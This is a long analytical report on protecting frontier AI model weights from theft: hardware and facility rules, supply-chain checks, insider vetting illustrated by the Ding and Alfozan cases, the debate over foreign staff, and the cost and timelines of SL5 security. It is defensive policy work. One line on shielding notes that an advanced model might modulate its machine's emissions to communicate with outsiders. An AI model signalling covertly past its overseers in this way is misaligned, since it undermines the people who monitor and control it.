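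A single-purpose device is attractive because it is simple. Engineers might be able to prove mathematically that it behaves as intended, which is probably impossible for an ordinary GPU with billions of transistors. A confidential-computing system depends on dozens of components, and a flaw in any of them can expose the weights.

The sealed modules that banks use contain fairly simple chips. A module for protecting model weights would have to hold something close to a full GPU, and a large model would need several modules with protected links between them. Leading firms estimate that tamper resistance strong enough to withstand attacks by states will take 18 months to four years to develop, and the complete module is probably several years from production. Someone would also have to decide who holds the keys and how to update the firmware without creating a vulnerability. Even a perfect module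 would not prevent distillation, because it would still output the model's answers.

### Buildings on the government model

Accelerators cannot resist physical tampering, so the building has to keep attackers out. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* takes its facility rules from ICD 705, the US intelligence community's directive on rooms for its most sensitive secrets. The standard divides sites into Red Zones, where people may store or process protected information, and Black Zones, which have no network path to that information.

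A Red Zone is a complete enclosure of walls, floor and ceiling. It has no windows unless a safety code requires them, and its walls muffle sound so that nobody outside can overhear conversations. Pipes, ducts and power lines may not leave gaps in the enclosure. Every entrance is a mantrap, a small space between two interlocking doors, with sensors that detect a second person following the first. Two authorised people must be present whenever anyone is inside.

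Alarms cover the entry points and the interior. Guards must respond within five minutes if protected material is accessible in the room, or within 15 if it is locked in approved containers. Weights on running servers presumably fall under the five-minute rule. Because an attacker might still install a device in the minutes before guards arrive, a company would also need to inspect its servers after any unexplained alarm.

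Other rules protect against side channels such as radio emissions and power use. The US government calls this protection TEMPEST. Red Zones need radio shielding and a separately conditioned power supply, and they allow no wireless devices, cameras or microphones. The machines that process the weights also go into shielded racks, which must weaken signals by 100 decibels (a factor of ten billion in power) across a wide range of frequencies.

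The shielding probably matters more for the keys than for the bulky weights. Another reason for shielding, according to the standard, is that an advanced model might vary its machine's emissions to communicate with someone outside.

The SL5 standard requires cables running from the weight enclaves out of the Red Zone to be in hardened conduit with alarms, even if their traffic is encrypted. Government rules require this only for unencrypted traffic. The stricter rule gives some protection if the encryption devices at either end have a flaw.

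The rules apply well beyond the data centre because any computer with network access to the protected information has to be in a Red Zone. Researchers would therefore work in windowless, shielded offices and could not connect from home. ICD 705 was written more for offices than for halls full of hot accelerators, and according to the standard, AI data centres may need their own rules. A company worried only about theft of weights and keys could adopt fewer rules than one that also fears sabotage.

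All of this is weaker than it would be under government practice, because the company's own chief security officer or site security manager approves the facility instead of a government authority. That person may be competent, but works for an employer that loses money every month the building stays closed.

### Components that arrive compromised

Guarding a building does not protect against hardware that was tampered with before it arrived. Someone at a factory could alter a chip's design to include a hidden way around its own protections, and the *SL5 Standard for AI Security* warns that such a change could bypass every other security mechanism. Later in the supply chain, someone could swap in a counterfeit part or load altered firmware. De Meulemeester and colleagues mention interposers that an attacker plants in a server before delivery, so the attacker would not have to enter the building.

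Much of the defence is careful purchasing. The standard applies the US government's guidance on supply-chain risk, NIST SP 800-161. A company lists its suppliers and how critical each one is, buys from approved manufacturers, and assesses them continuously. It writes its security requirements into contracts that also bind subcontractors, and it screens the people who work on critical parts. Where it can, it buys from several suppliers, so an attacker must compromise more than one.

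That last rule is hard to follow for accelerators, the most important component. Jain and colleagues cite an estimate that NVIDIA has about 92 per cent of the market. The standard allows for such cases and calls for other precautions instead, but no precaution really replaces a second source. The US government runs a Trusted Foundry programme for chips it needs to rely on, but private companies can't use the programme unless they are working on a government contract.

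The company also inspects critical hardware with X-rays, materials analysis and electrical tests, both before first use and at intervals afterwards. It tests a sample of accelerators to confirm that they block the host from accessing their memory, produce valid attestations and reject unsigned firmware.

Sampling works well against common faults and badly against a targeted one. Suppose a company receives 10,000 accelerators and tests 100. If 5 per cent of them lack a working protection, the sample will almost certainly include one:

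1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.994

If an intelligence agency has altered a single chip, the sample has a 1 per cent chance of including it, and tests on that chip might still miss a backdoor that stays inactive until it receives a particular signal. X-rays should find an extra circuit board under a memory module more easily than a small change among billions of transistors. Inspection is therefore most effective against counterfeiters and tampering in transit, and least effective against a state with influence at the factory.

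A company that wants better protections in a chip has to ask for them early. Makers fix a chip's design at tape-out, when they send it to the factory, and any security feature not in the design by then has to wait for a later generation. Under the standard, companies are to approach vendors while they are still planning a chip's architecture, and to write the features into their purchase contracts. To meet the task force's target date, a company therefore has to make some of these decisions now. It can verify larger blocks of code without the vendor's help, but it can't add tamper protection to a finished chip, and the servers it has already bought will have weak memory encryption until it replaces them.

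## Vetting, monitoring and limiting the people with access

People run every control on networks, chips and buildings. The engineer who sets the egress limit for a weight enclave could raise it. Someone holds the key that signs approved code, someone else maintains the list of software that attestation accepts, and a courier carries the encrypted drives. Better hardware can shrink this group and make misconduct easier to spot, but it can't eliminate the group because engineers have to be able to repair and update the system.

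An insider may misuse their access willingly, under pressure or because someone has deceived them. Money is the obvious motive, and it may come as a job offer instead of a bribe. Others have a grievance, perhaps over a missed promotion, or act out of conviction, as Ana Montes did when she spied for Cuba. A foreign government can pressure an employee by threatening their relatives. A deceived insider may not know that anything is wrong, for example when a small favour they do for a colleague lets that colleague get past a check.

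Insiders often don't need to hack anything. In the US Department of Justice's *Two Former Twitter Employees And A Saudi National Charged In Plot*, prosecutors accused employees of looking up private account information on behalf of Saudi officials. A background check before hiring would find some warning signs, such as heavy debts, but not a grievance or job offer that comes years later.

### Linwei Ding and Google

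Linwei Ding, a Chinese-born software engineer, joined Google in 2019 and worked on software that helps GPUs run AI efficiently in its data centres. The job gave him access to confidential documents about Google's hardware. According to the US Department of Justice's *Indictment* (2024), he started uploading material from these documents to a personal account in May 2022. He copied text into the notes application on his work laptop, converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded those. By May 2023 he had uploaded more than 500 files.

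Within weeks of the first upload, a Chinese start-up called Rongshu offered him the post of chief technology officer at about $14,800 a month. He later founded his own company in China, Zhisuan, and told investors that it could copy and upgrade Google's computing platform. He did not tell Google about either company.

The files described Google's own AI chips, its GPU systems, a custom networking card, and the software that joins thousands of chips into one supercomputer, according to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. The files would help someone build a data centre for training models, but none of the charges concerned model weights.

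Ding got past Google's defences, which look quite good on paper. The indictment says that Google logged file transfers, limited network access for employees travelling to China, and compared the location of each employee's badge scans with that of their computer. The Wire China, a magazine on Chinese business that followed the trial, reports that copying and pasting removed details, such as a document's author and folder, that Google's software used to recognise confidential material. It also reports that while Ding was in China, he had his intern scan his badge at the office. His laptop's internet address should have revealed that he was away, but Google did not flag the mismatch.

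Google did notice a later batch of 66 files that Ding uploaded in December 2023. When an investigator called him in China to ask whether he was looking for another job, Ding said no and signed a statement that he had deleted any confidential material in his possession. The investigator closed the case without discovering the hundreds of earlier uploads.

A tip from outside the company exposed Ding. It concerned a presentation he had given to investors in Beijing. Google suspended his access about an hour after the tip arrived, reviewed his past activity and found the uploads. By then he had resigned. The next morning he entered the campus on a guest badge and deleted thousands of PDFs from his laptop before Google locked it. The FBI searched his home on 6 January 2024, the day before he was due to fly to Beijing on a one-way ticket.

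In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reported that Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage convictions in August because prosecutors hadn't shown that Ding intended or knew that his conduct would benefit China's government. The judge upheld the trade-secret convictions but described the theft as "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*.

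On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison and two years of supervised release, and ordered him to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution. He was also fined $2,500 according to Miller's *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (2026), or $25,000 according to Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026). Ding is appealing, and the State Department has since sanctioned his business network (MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*).

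It is unclear how much damage Ding did. His lawyer told the jury that Ding never used, transferred or tried to sell the files, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* (2026). An expert witness for the defence found it very implausible that anyone could rebuild Google's system from the files. Even if so, stolen weights would not need rebuilding, so a similarly disorganised thief who obtained them would have a working model.

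### The recorder at OpenAI

The second case has not reached trial, and the defendant, Abdulrahman Alfozan, is presumed innocent. Alfozan, a 35-year-old Saudi national, joined OpenAI as an engineer in July 2025. On 30 September 2026, OpenAI staff found an audio recorder wrapped in toilet paper and plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room in San Francisco. The company used the room to discuss research, product plans and dealings with governments, according to *Saudi Engineer Arrested For Allegedly Planting Recording Device* (Kanchwala, 2026).

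The room had no camera, but ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026) reports that footage from elsewhere in the building showed Alfozan near the room, which he was not authorized to use, about half a dozen times that month. OpenAI then added a camera as a trap, and according to the FBI, it recorded him entering the room and checking behind the television. The criminal complaint also alleges that he had asked a workplace software tool about meeting rooms, their capacities and calendars, and that security staff found a second recorder in a bag with his wallet and identification.

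Federal agents arrested Alfozan on 9 October, and OpenAI fired him. On 6 November he pleaded not guilty to one count of intercepting oral communications, which carries up to five years in prison. Prosecutors had said that he booked one-way flights to Saudi Arabia for himself and his family, that the Saudi government originally paid for his wife's and son's tickets, and that a member of the Saudi military later rebooked them. The defence replied that the member of the military is his wife's brother-in-law and that she left because of a visa problem. These details come from 凤凰网's *OpenAI会议室窃听案* (2026), a Chinese report that relays the *Wall Street Journal*'s reporting.

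A judge first held Alfozan without bail as a flight risk, after prosecutors pointed to his frequent contact with a member of the Saudi royal family (Al-Monitor, *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case*, 2026). He was free on bond by 25 November (Combs, *Saudi man suspected of spying on OpenAI released on bond*, 2026). The complaint does not explain what he might have wanted to do with any recordings, and the charge does not require prosecutors to show that he worked for a foreign state.

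OpenAI said it had no indication that he had improperly accessed or taken model weights, source code or customer data. A recorder in an executive meeting room could still help someone steal weights, for instance by revealing where the company keeps a new model and who looks after it.

Neither case is a known theft of weights, but both suggest that detection depends heavily on luck. Google learned of most of Ding's uploads because somebody outside the company recognised what he was doing, and OpenAI found a recorder behind a television. Both might have gone undetected for longer if Ding had pitched to investors in private and the recorder had sent its data to a hidden receiver and then failed.

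### Fewer people, and nobody alone

The simplest way to reduce the risk from insiders is to have fewer of them. Suppose, purely for illustration, that each person who can copy the weights has a one in 1,000 chance of turning against the company in a given year. With 1,000 such people, the chance that at least one does is

1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63

With 30 people, it is about 0.03. Some of RAND's experts wanted to cut the number of people with access to the low tens for roughly this reason. A restricted interface to the weights lets a company make that cut without dismissing anyone.

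Two-person integrity goes further by forbidding anyone to perform a sensitive action, or be in a sensitive place, alone. The SL5 Task Force's *Security Architecture Overview* applies it to Red Zones, the rooms for protected information. For critical operations on a model, the paper calls for dual authorisation, in which the system carries out a command only after two people approve it. A single thief among the 30 would then need a partner. There are 435 possible pairs. If people turned independently, each pair would have a one in a million chance of containing two thieves, and the yearly risk would fall from 3 per cent to about 0.04 per cent.

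Real colleagues aren't independent, so the benefit is smaller. A spy can recruit a friend or mislead a subordinate. Ding's intern told the court that Ding had not mentioned the fundraising trip, and that employees often scanned badges for one another after Google began requiring office attendance. An approver who clicks "yes" to dozens of requests a day would give little more protection than the intern did. The second person should probably come from a different team, see the stated reason for the request and be able to refuse it without getting in trouble with a manager.

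Logging helps when a theft involves an unusual action. According to testimony reported by The Wire China, each day Google's main activity log captured about three trillion data points across its workforce, and a separate tool recorded six million uploads and downloads. If software wrongly flagged one in 10,000 of those transfers, it would produce 600 false alarms a day. Ding's files were also small. Even at a megabyte per page, the roughly 14,000 pages he took would total 14 gigabytes, under 1 per cent of the size of the two-terabyte model in the earlier examples.

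A weight enclave is much easier to monitor because few people work there, they run only approved programs, and almost nobody has a reason to move a large file. Investigators can check every large transfer instead of relying on software to find a suspicious one among millions. But this works only if someone other than the administrators keeps the logs, since an administrator who can copy the weights may also be able to delete the record.

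When a log shows suspicious activity, the investigator also has to check what the employee did earlier. Google asked Ding to certify that he had deleted his copies, and relied on his word when it already had records of the earlier uploads. A signed statement may help in court later, but it does not remove a copy that the employee has kept.

Departures need similar care, because someone who has decided to leave has less to lose. Ding resigned on 26 December 2023 and kept his access until the tip arrived days later. In that time he tried to open internal documents, and Google's systems blocked some of the attempts. Google did not collect his laptop until 4 January. A company could end access to sensitive systems on the day of resignation, review the person's recent transfers before their last day, and replace any keys or passwords they knew. For people who handled weights, it should do this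 even when the departure is friendly, because otherwise it would act only once it suspected someone.

### Five tiers of clearance

Governments manage this problem with security clearances. The SL5 Task Force proposes a private version called the Sensitivity Levels (SenL) Framework, which sorts staff by their access into five tiers, from SenL-1 to SenL-5. The checks and obligations increase with each tier. A separate document defines the tiers in detail, and the table shows the lowest and highest.

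| | SenL-1 | SenL-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Vetting | Baseline checks | Verified interviews with the person and with references, as at SenL-4 |
| Rescreening | Every 18 months | Every 13 months |
| Monitoring | Periodic checks | Intensive monitoring of the person's use of restricted systems |
| Obligations | Standard non-disclosure agreement | Special rules for custodians of the weights, and restrictions after leaving |
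| Entry to Red Zones | Only with an escort | Without an escort, but never alone |

SenL-2 to SenL-4 fall between these two levels, and only SenL-5 allows unescorted entry to a Red Zone. The SL5 Task Force's *Personnel Screening* also requires a new check when someone moves to a role in a higher tier or when monitoring finds something worrying. A new employee may start work before vetting is complete if other controls compensate for the missing check.

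The regular intervals look too long to catch much by themselves. If Google had screened Ding just before his first upload in May 2022, his next check would not have come until June 2023 even at the strictest interval, after he had finished uploading the first 500 files. Alfozan had worked at OpenAI for less than 15 months when the recorder appeared, so an 18-month check would not yet have been due. Checks triggered by events, such as a strange transfer or an unexplained absence, seem more useful than shortening the interval from 18 months to 13.

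The SL5 Task Force calls the tiers the strongest version of government clearance that a private company can feasibly run. It still regards vetting for the top tiers as an open research problem, and is developing a government partnership as the alternative. Government officials would use their existing powers to investigate people and decide who may have access, and government rules would set how often to repeat the investigation. This would give the strongest assurance, but it requires a willing government and may need new legislation.

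A government can check things that a company can't. Ding spent five months in China from October 2022, while working for Rongshu. Border records would show such a trip, and an intelligence agency might know about the people he met there. Google could ask Ding about his travels, but he had already shown he would lie. The SL5 Task Force thinks companies running their own tiers would benefit greatly if governments shared information with them. This may be a more realistic first step than full clearances.

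Vetting has to cover suppliers' staff, no matter who does it. A tier system that covered only Anthropic's employees would have left out the contractors who used Mythos Preview without permission.

### What employment law allows

American employers cannot investigate their staff as an intelligence agency would, because state laws on privacy, consumer reports and automated decisions limit background checks. Most of these laws were written with ordinary jobs in mind. California's laws matter most because most leading US developers have their headquarters there.

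California's Investigative Consumer Reporting Agencies Act applies when an employer pays an outside firm for an investigative report on a worker or applicant. According to *Vetting Foreign AI Talent*, an article in the online law and security policy journal Just Security, the employer must disclose in writing the nature and scope of the inquiry, get written permission, and give the person the right to request a copy of the report.

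Showing an applicant a report that their business partner has links to a foreign spy agency might warn the agency and reveal how the investigators found out. Tom Lyons of the 2430 Group, an organisation that works against economic espionage, told the Senate Judiciary Committee that the law can stop companies from running checks on foreign influence at all.

The right to a copy lets applicants correct errors in the report, though. Investigators can confuse people who share a name, and their sources may be out of date. Just Security proposes two remedies, but both could leave such errors uncorrected. In the first, the government would keep the sensitive material and give the company only a recommendation on access, which could build on the vetting help that a June 2026 presidential memorandum offers. In the second, Congress would override the state procedures for a narrow set of sensitive AI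 jobs. Either would be fairer if the applicant could appeal to a reviewer with clearance to read the file.

### Deemed exports and technology control plans

Export law adds a restriction based directly on nationality. Under US rules, releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign national inside the United States counts as an export to that person's country, known as a deemed export. If an Indian engineer in San Francisco opens a controlled chip design on a colleague's screen, the law treats the design as exported to India, so the employer may need a licence beforehand. The rule does not apply to US permanent residents.

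Chipmakers, aerospace firms and universities have worked under the rule for decades. They normally comply through a technology control plan, which sets out in writing who may see which controlled technology and on what conditions. The Commerce Department looks for six elements in such a plan: management commitment, physical security, information security, staff screening, training and self-evaluation. A good plan lets most employees work freely and isolates the few cases that need a licence.

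An aircraft maker can lock away documents that contain controlled technology, but an AI model can also produce new technical information on request. A Just Security article argues that some of this information may itself fall under export controls. A foreign researcher who tests whether an unreleased model can help with chemical weapons might receive controlled information just by doing the test properly. The article therefore recommends logging the prompts people give internal models and the outputs they receive, as well as which files they open.

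Each licence application covers one person. Officials review that person's résumé for the risk of passing technology on, and the employer has to keep them away from the controlled work while it waits for a decision. Some exceptions let employers release technology to nationals of partner countries without a licence, but no comparable exception covers Chinese nationals. Under the stricter arms-export rules, the policy is to refuse all licences for Chinese nationals. In Just Security's view, this policy would usually exclude them from work designed to draw out weapons-related answers, such as some biological and nuclear tests, but not from work on a company's models in general.

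### The dispute over foreign staff

American AI research depends heavily on people from abroad. About 70 per cent of leading AI researchers in the United States in July 2023 were foreign-born or had studied abroad, according to an estimate by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology cited in Just Security. MacroPolo, a think tank that tracked AI talent, found that 38 per cent of researchers who published at leading AI conferences, including NeurIPS 2024, had earned their first degree in China, up from 29 per cent five years earlier. It also found that 72 per cent of China-educated AI researchers worked at US institutions.

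Companies do not publish how many foreign nationals work on frontier models, and many people who were born or educated abroad have since become citizens. Still, these figures make it very likely that a broad ban would remove a large part of the staff. Officials in the Trump administration suggested barring foreign employees from frontier models, *The Information* reported, but industry objections kept the idea out of a June 2026 executive order. That month, a licence order led Anthropic to temporarily cut off its foreign staff's access to two models.

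There is a serious argument for some restriction by nationality. A state has more power over its own citizens than over foreigners, particularly if their parents or children still live there. China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 obliges citizens to support the state's intelligence work. A loyal employee may still give in when an official threatens a relative. Nationality is also easy to establish from a passport, whereas people can hide their contacts, debts and sympathies. Since a thief needs only one copy, a company might reasonably accept a crude rule for the few jobs that allow someone to move the weights.

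The argument weakens as the rule covers more people. Suppose that a company has 400 foreign employees, each with a one in 200 chance of becoming a threat, and 600 American employees, each with a one in 1,000 chance. (Both rates are invented.) Banning the foreign employees would remove two of the 2.6 expected threats, but also 398 people who would never have become threats, many of whom the company couldn't easily replace. Moving the weights behind an interface that only 30 people can bypass would reduce the risk from all 1,000 employees without excluding anyone from research.

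Restrictions based on nationality would also have missed some of the known thieves. Ding was in the final stages of getting a US green card in 2020, so he was probably a permanent resident, and therefore exempt from the deemed-export rule, when he started copying files. Chenguang Gong, an engineer in California, stole more than 3,600 files, including technology for detecting nuclear missile launches. He is a citizen of both the United States and China and received 46 months in prison, according to the US Department of Justice. Montes was an American working in American intelligence. Ding and Gong both had ties to China, which is a reason to examine people's foreign ties rather than their nationality.

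If American companies turn foreign researchers away, some will take what they know to a competitor in China. China already recruits researchers through programmes such as Qiming, including people with no previous connection to the country. Losing them might hurt the United States more than the theft that the ban was meant to prevent, because a good researcher can keep producing new models after a stolen one is out of date. Suspicion alone can drive researchers away. Under the first Trump administration's China Initiative, prosecutors brought mostly unsuccessful cases against academics of Chinese origin. Rights groups criticised the initiative, and the Biden administration ended it in 2022.

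Just Security proposes vetting people by what they can access and whom they deal with. Most employees would need only a check of their immigration status and a search of government watch lists. Those who use unreleased models or run weapons-related tests would have their "substantive contacts" reviewed. The term comes from the arms-export rules and covers regular travel to certain countries, continuing contact with their agents or nationals, business or financial ties, and other signs that the person might pass technology on. The few who could move raw weights or switch off a model's safeguards would face something close to a government clearance investigation, with a detailed questionnaire and continuous checks, including for foreign influence and money problems.

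A review of Ding's contacts could have found that he had been talking to a recruiter in China since 2020, had taken a job there and had spent months in Beijing. Such a review would work less well against a resentful American with no foreign ties, so the company would still need the two-person rule. It could also become a nationality test in practice, because nearly every immigrant has relatives and friends in their home country. Reviewers would have to distinguish weekly calls to a mother in Shanghai from a paid post at a Shanghai start-up, and record why they treated a contact as a risk.

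For most jobs, access and contacts still seem a better basis for vetting than nationality. The choice is harder for the very few people who can copy the weights. A company may decide that it cannot protect an employee whose family lives under a hostile government, and that keeping the employee out of a job with that access is safer for them too. It could still leave the rest of its research open to them.

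### Privacy and whistleblowing

Intensive monitoring intrudes on employees' privacy. A company that fully follows SenL-5 would learn about an employee's finances, friendships and travel, and would record much of what they do at work. Investigations can also reach employees' families. The complaint against Alfozan cites prompts about building and encrypting a recorder from a chatbot account linked to his wife, though Kanchwala reports no charges against her. Employees who control the weights may accept this scrutiny, but those who never work with a model have less reason to.

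The monitoring could also discourage employees from reporting dangers. An employee who suspects that the company is hiding a safety problem may gather and copy documents and speak to an outsider, which looks much like the start of a theft to security software. The US Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 shields people who disclose a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer to report a suspected crime, and California's frontier AI law protects some employees who report catastrophic risks. Neither law helps much if employees stay silent because they expect a manager to read the monitoring log before they can make a report.

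Companies can reduce this conflict because a whistleblower almost never needs the weights. A memo about a failed safety test is only a few kilobytes, so it could easily be sent even under an egress limit so low that leaking a model would take years. A company could therefore guard the weights very strictly, monitor ordinary documents more lightly, and let staff contact regulators through a channel that the security team cannot read. Restrictions on former staff need similar limits. An agreement can protect the weights by forbidding a former custodian from describing the enclave's defences, but it should not forbid them from telling a regulator that the defences don't work, because that would protect only the company.

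## Why the most capable states are hard to stop

The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* assumes an attacker in OC5, RAND's strongest class. Such an attacker has about 1,000 experts working for years, a state's infrastructure and a budget of up to $1 billion.

Spread over 1,000 people and four years, the $1 billion budget comes to $250,000 per person per year, which would cover little beyond salaries and expenses. Such an operation is possible only because the state already has the tools. RAND (2024) gives some idea of the scale. US spy agencies carried out 231 cyber operations in 2011 and planned to place millions of implants (hidden programs or devices) in other people's systems. In 2020 the US Defense Department set aside at least $3.7 billion for cyber operations. An FBI director implied in 2023 that China had more than 175,000 hackers, and even North Korea allegedly spends $400 million to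 $800 million on this work.

The standard assumes a state would make a $1 billion effort because a model that can automate AI research might help its owner build better models very quickly, and a rival state would badly want to have that ability or deny it to others. No state would spend that much just to avoid the cost of a training run, for which the highest figure RAND cited in 2024 was $200 million.

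### What a state has that a gang lacks

A state's stock of zero-days can be large even for a single product. OpenSSL, which encrypts a great deal of internet traffic, had 21 high-severity flaws reported over nine years. If a state had found each of them two years before the public did, it would have held four or five at any given time. The two-year lead is an assumption, but RAND describes many attackers who found flaws years before anyone reported them.

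Attackers can exploit some of these flaws even if the victim makes no mistake. Jeffrey Ladish, who used to work on security at Anthropic, described one in *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights* (2024). The Israeli company NSO Group sold governments a tool that sent an iPhone a PDF disguised as an image. The phone processed the file without the owner tapping anything, which gave the attacker control of the phone, and then deleted the message.

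States are also good at finding the weakest supplier. The United States had spent more than $50 billion on the F-35 fighter's intellectual property when China stole many of the designs. According to Ladish, the hackers broke into some of the less secure companies on the project and used that access to reach others. A frontier developer also depends on cloud companies, chipmakers, software suppliers and contractors, and it can't inspect all of them as closely as itself.

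Data from earlier thefts can help a state recruit insiders. Chinese hackers took 22 million records from the US government's personnel office, including information from security clearance forms, which ask about debts, past relationships and foreign contacts. An AI company that hires former officials because they have already been vetted may therefore be hiring people about whom a foreign agency holds personal information.

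A large operation can try all of this at once. AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025) sketches one in which hackers attack the network while recruiters approach employees of every rank. Other teams tamper with hardware before delivery and measure the data centre's power use and radio emissions, with a physical break-in as a fallback. If one team fails, the attackers can wait for a new software flaw or for an employee to run into debt.

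Ladish thinks the most capable states can break into almost any target, but not all of them, because each use of a zero-day may expose it and a replacement can cost millions of dollars. They have to prioritize, and a company that is number 400 on a state's list of targets gets a much weaker attack than one near the top.

### How small chances add up

RAND notes that its categories of attack can often act as independent paths to the weights. If each of n independent routes has a chance p of success, the chance that at least one works is

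1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

The table applies this, using invented chances, to nine routes (one for each of RAND's categories) and to 27 routes (three separate attempts in each category over several years).

| Chance that each route works | At least one of 9 works | At least one of 27 works |
|---|---|---|
| 1 per cent | 9 per cent | 24 per cent |
| 5 per cent | 37 per cent | 75 per cent |
| 10 per cent | 61 per cent | 94 per cent |

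A company that stops 95 per cent of attempts on every route would probably still lose the weights to a patient attacker. To hold the total risk to 10 per cent, it has to keep the risk on each of the nine routes to about 1.2 per cent, or on each of the 27 to 0.4 per cent.

Real routes are not independent, and in some ways this helps the defender. A tight egress limit, if it holds, blocks most of the routes that run over the network. In the extreme case where all nine routes depend on that one limit, and it fails 5 per cent of the time, the total risk is 5 per cent, rather than the 37 per cent it would be if the routes were independent. A failed attempt can also spoil the others. If guards catch someone with a listening device, the company will search the building and may find the technician who let them in.

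Attackers can combine partial successes that would not be enough on their own. For example, a stolen email account might reveal which technician is in debt, and the attackers might then recruit that technician to plug in the device they need.

The assumption of independence is much more dangerous when a defender uses it to count layers of protection. RAND's SL5 benchmark calls for eight layers. If each failed independently one time in five, all eight would fail together about once in 390,000 attempts. But if there is a 1 per cent chance that an administrator who controls all eight is working for the thief, the risk is at least 1 per cent, roughly 4,000 times higher. Adding a ninth layer under the same administrator would not bring the risk below 1 per cent.

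The share of staff who work for a foreign state is therefore important, but nobody knows it. *Security Forecast* (Dean, 2025), a supplement to the scenario *AI 2027*, assumes that 0.5 per cent of the people with access to a leading US company's research secrets are compromised, rising to 1 per cent in 2026. The lower figure roughly matches the proportion of spies among the 1,000 most important people on the Manhattan Project. If 0.5 per cent of the people who can copy the weights are also spies, a group of 1,000 almost certainly includes one, and a group of 30 has a 14 per cent chance of including one. The chance that the group of 30 includes two, enough to defeat two-person approval, is about 1 per cent.

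### What the defender pays

Ladish guesses that full protection would take about a third of an AI company's budget, but says the estimate is not well calibrated. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* puts the cost of full-scale secure data centres at tens of billions of dollars. Slower research may hurt a company more than the spending. Engineers on an isolated network can't simply download a new software library or move a training run to another site, and each delay gives competitors time to catch up.

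Staff may also leave. A US government background check can take months or years, and may be hardest for the many researchers from abroad. Dean Ball, then a research fellow at George Mason University, told AI Frontiers that top engineers would join a start-up rather than live in rural North Dakota. Nevo replied in the same article that the strictest rules would apply only to the small groups who work directly with the weights. That is true of the rules for the weights themselves, but the SL5 Standard's Red Zone rules would affect many more people.

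Security specialists are scarce too. Anthropic's security team grew quickly, from two part-time people in 2022 to a few dozen by early 2024, but the standard assumes an opponent with 1,000 people. Ladish thinks the best defenders work at technology companies and the best attackers work for governments. A company therefore has trouble testing whether its defences are good enough without government help, because the testers it can hire are less skilled than a leading state's hackers and can't legally plant a spy or tamper with a supplier's products.

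Even a company that could afford all this might decide against it. Suppose better security costs $10 billion and cuts the chance of theft by 20 percentage points. If a theft would cost the company $30 billion, the spending saves it an expected $6 billion, which is less than it spent. If the theft would also do $200 billion of harm to everyone else, the same spending saves an expected $46 billion in total. Nevo calls this an externality, and adds that a company that pays for security alone is at a disadvantage against rivals that spend the money on something else.

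Anthropic relied on a similar argument when it rewrote its safety policy in February 2026, writing that the strongest safeguards might be "outright impossible to implement without collective action" and citing RAND's judgement of SL5 as an example. The argument is convenient for a company that would rather not pay for the safeguards, but it is fairly strong at SL5, where the rules would cut the model off from paying customers. It is much weaker for the cheaper measures at SL3 and SL4.

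### How long SL5 would take

In 2024 RAND wrote that achieving SL5 was "currently not possible". According to Ladish, the 2023 interim version of RAND's study suggested that some of the necessary research might take as long as five years. That research would then end in about 2028, close to the SL5 Task Force's target of 2028 or 2029.

The Task Force wants companies to be able to switch to SL5 within six months of deciding to, which is possible only if they already have suitable buildings and chips. MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, reports that Thiergart's team is building prototypes of mock SL5 data centres in coordination with frontier companies. But the Task Force's *Open Questions* list still includes whether suitable accelerators will be available in time and how to screen staff who are not US citizens.

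Companies are building AI data centres at record speed. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, from the think tank IAPS, warns that these centres are not on track to withstand attacks by advanced states. Many of their parts come from China, and *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) says that bringing those supply chains home will take years. Even if everything goes to plan, a company that discovers its model can automate AI research would be guarding it with weaker defences for six months, which is a long time to be exposed.

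Nevo proposes that the US government speed this up with a national sprint over two to three years, led by the White House. For software, the National Security Agency (NSA) would pass on its techniques for auditing code, and the defence research agency DARPA would develop ways to rewrite insecure programs automatically. Leading developers can have billions of lines of code, too many for engineers to rewrite by hand. The government would also share some of its own tamper-protection technology, which it has been reluctant to release, and help to screen staff, as it already does for nuclear plants.

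After a feasibility study, the government would fund small pilot sites that could run models but not train them. In an emergency, these sites could also house a model whose developer realised only after training how dangerous it was. Full-scale sites would follow, owned by the government and run with companies, like the national laboratories. Every quarter, the NSA, the military's Cyber Command and the CIA would attack important AI systems using real zero-days, break-ins and deception, and the companies would have to fix the weaknesses these attacks exposed.

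Nevo argues that developing these tools would not slow AI down, because nobody would have to use them until they were needed. That seems mostly right, though the work would compete for the same few specialists that companies need today. The schedule looks optimistic, because a study, a pilot and a very large construction project would be hard to fit one after another into three years. Nevo does not give dates for each stage.

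Dean forecasts an even faster move from SL3 to SL5, in about 12 months, assuming that the government treats the project as a top priority and that AI systems with superhuman security skills help. Security professionals whom Dean polled anonymously at workshops tended to agree that SL5 would take more than six months even with top-priority help. Twelve months might be enough to rewrite software, but it seems very unlikely to be enough to design and make new chips.

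### Whether a file in use can be protected for two years

People who work on AI risk disagree about whether these measures would be enough. Some think a reasonable goal is an 80 to 90 per cent chance that a top-priority effort by a state such as China fails to steal the weights within two years. Others, including some with long experience in high-security work, think no set of measures could keep a file in daily use from such an attacker for that long. They also expect companies to reject the strictest rules, adopt weaker ones and call them equivalent.

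The optimists' goal is more demanding than it may look. A 90 per cent chance over two years means a risk of about 0.4 per cent in each month. Dean's definition of the highest security level for weights is a 95 per cent chance of holding out against an attempt to steal them in under two months. If a company met that standard and faced such attempts back to back, its chance of lasting two years would be

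0.95¹² ≈ 0.54

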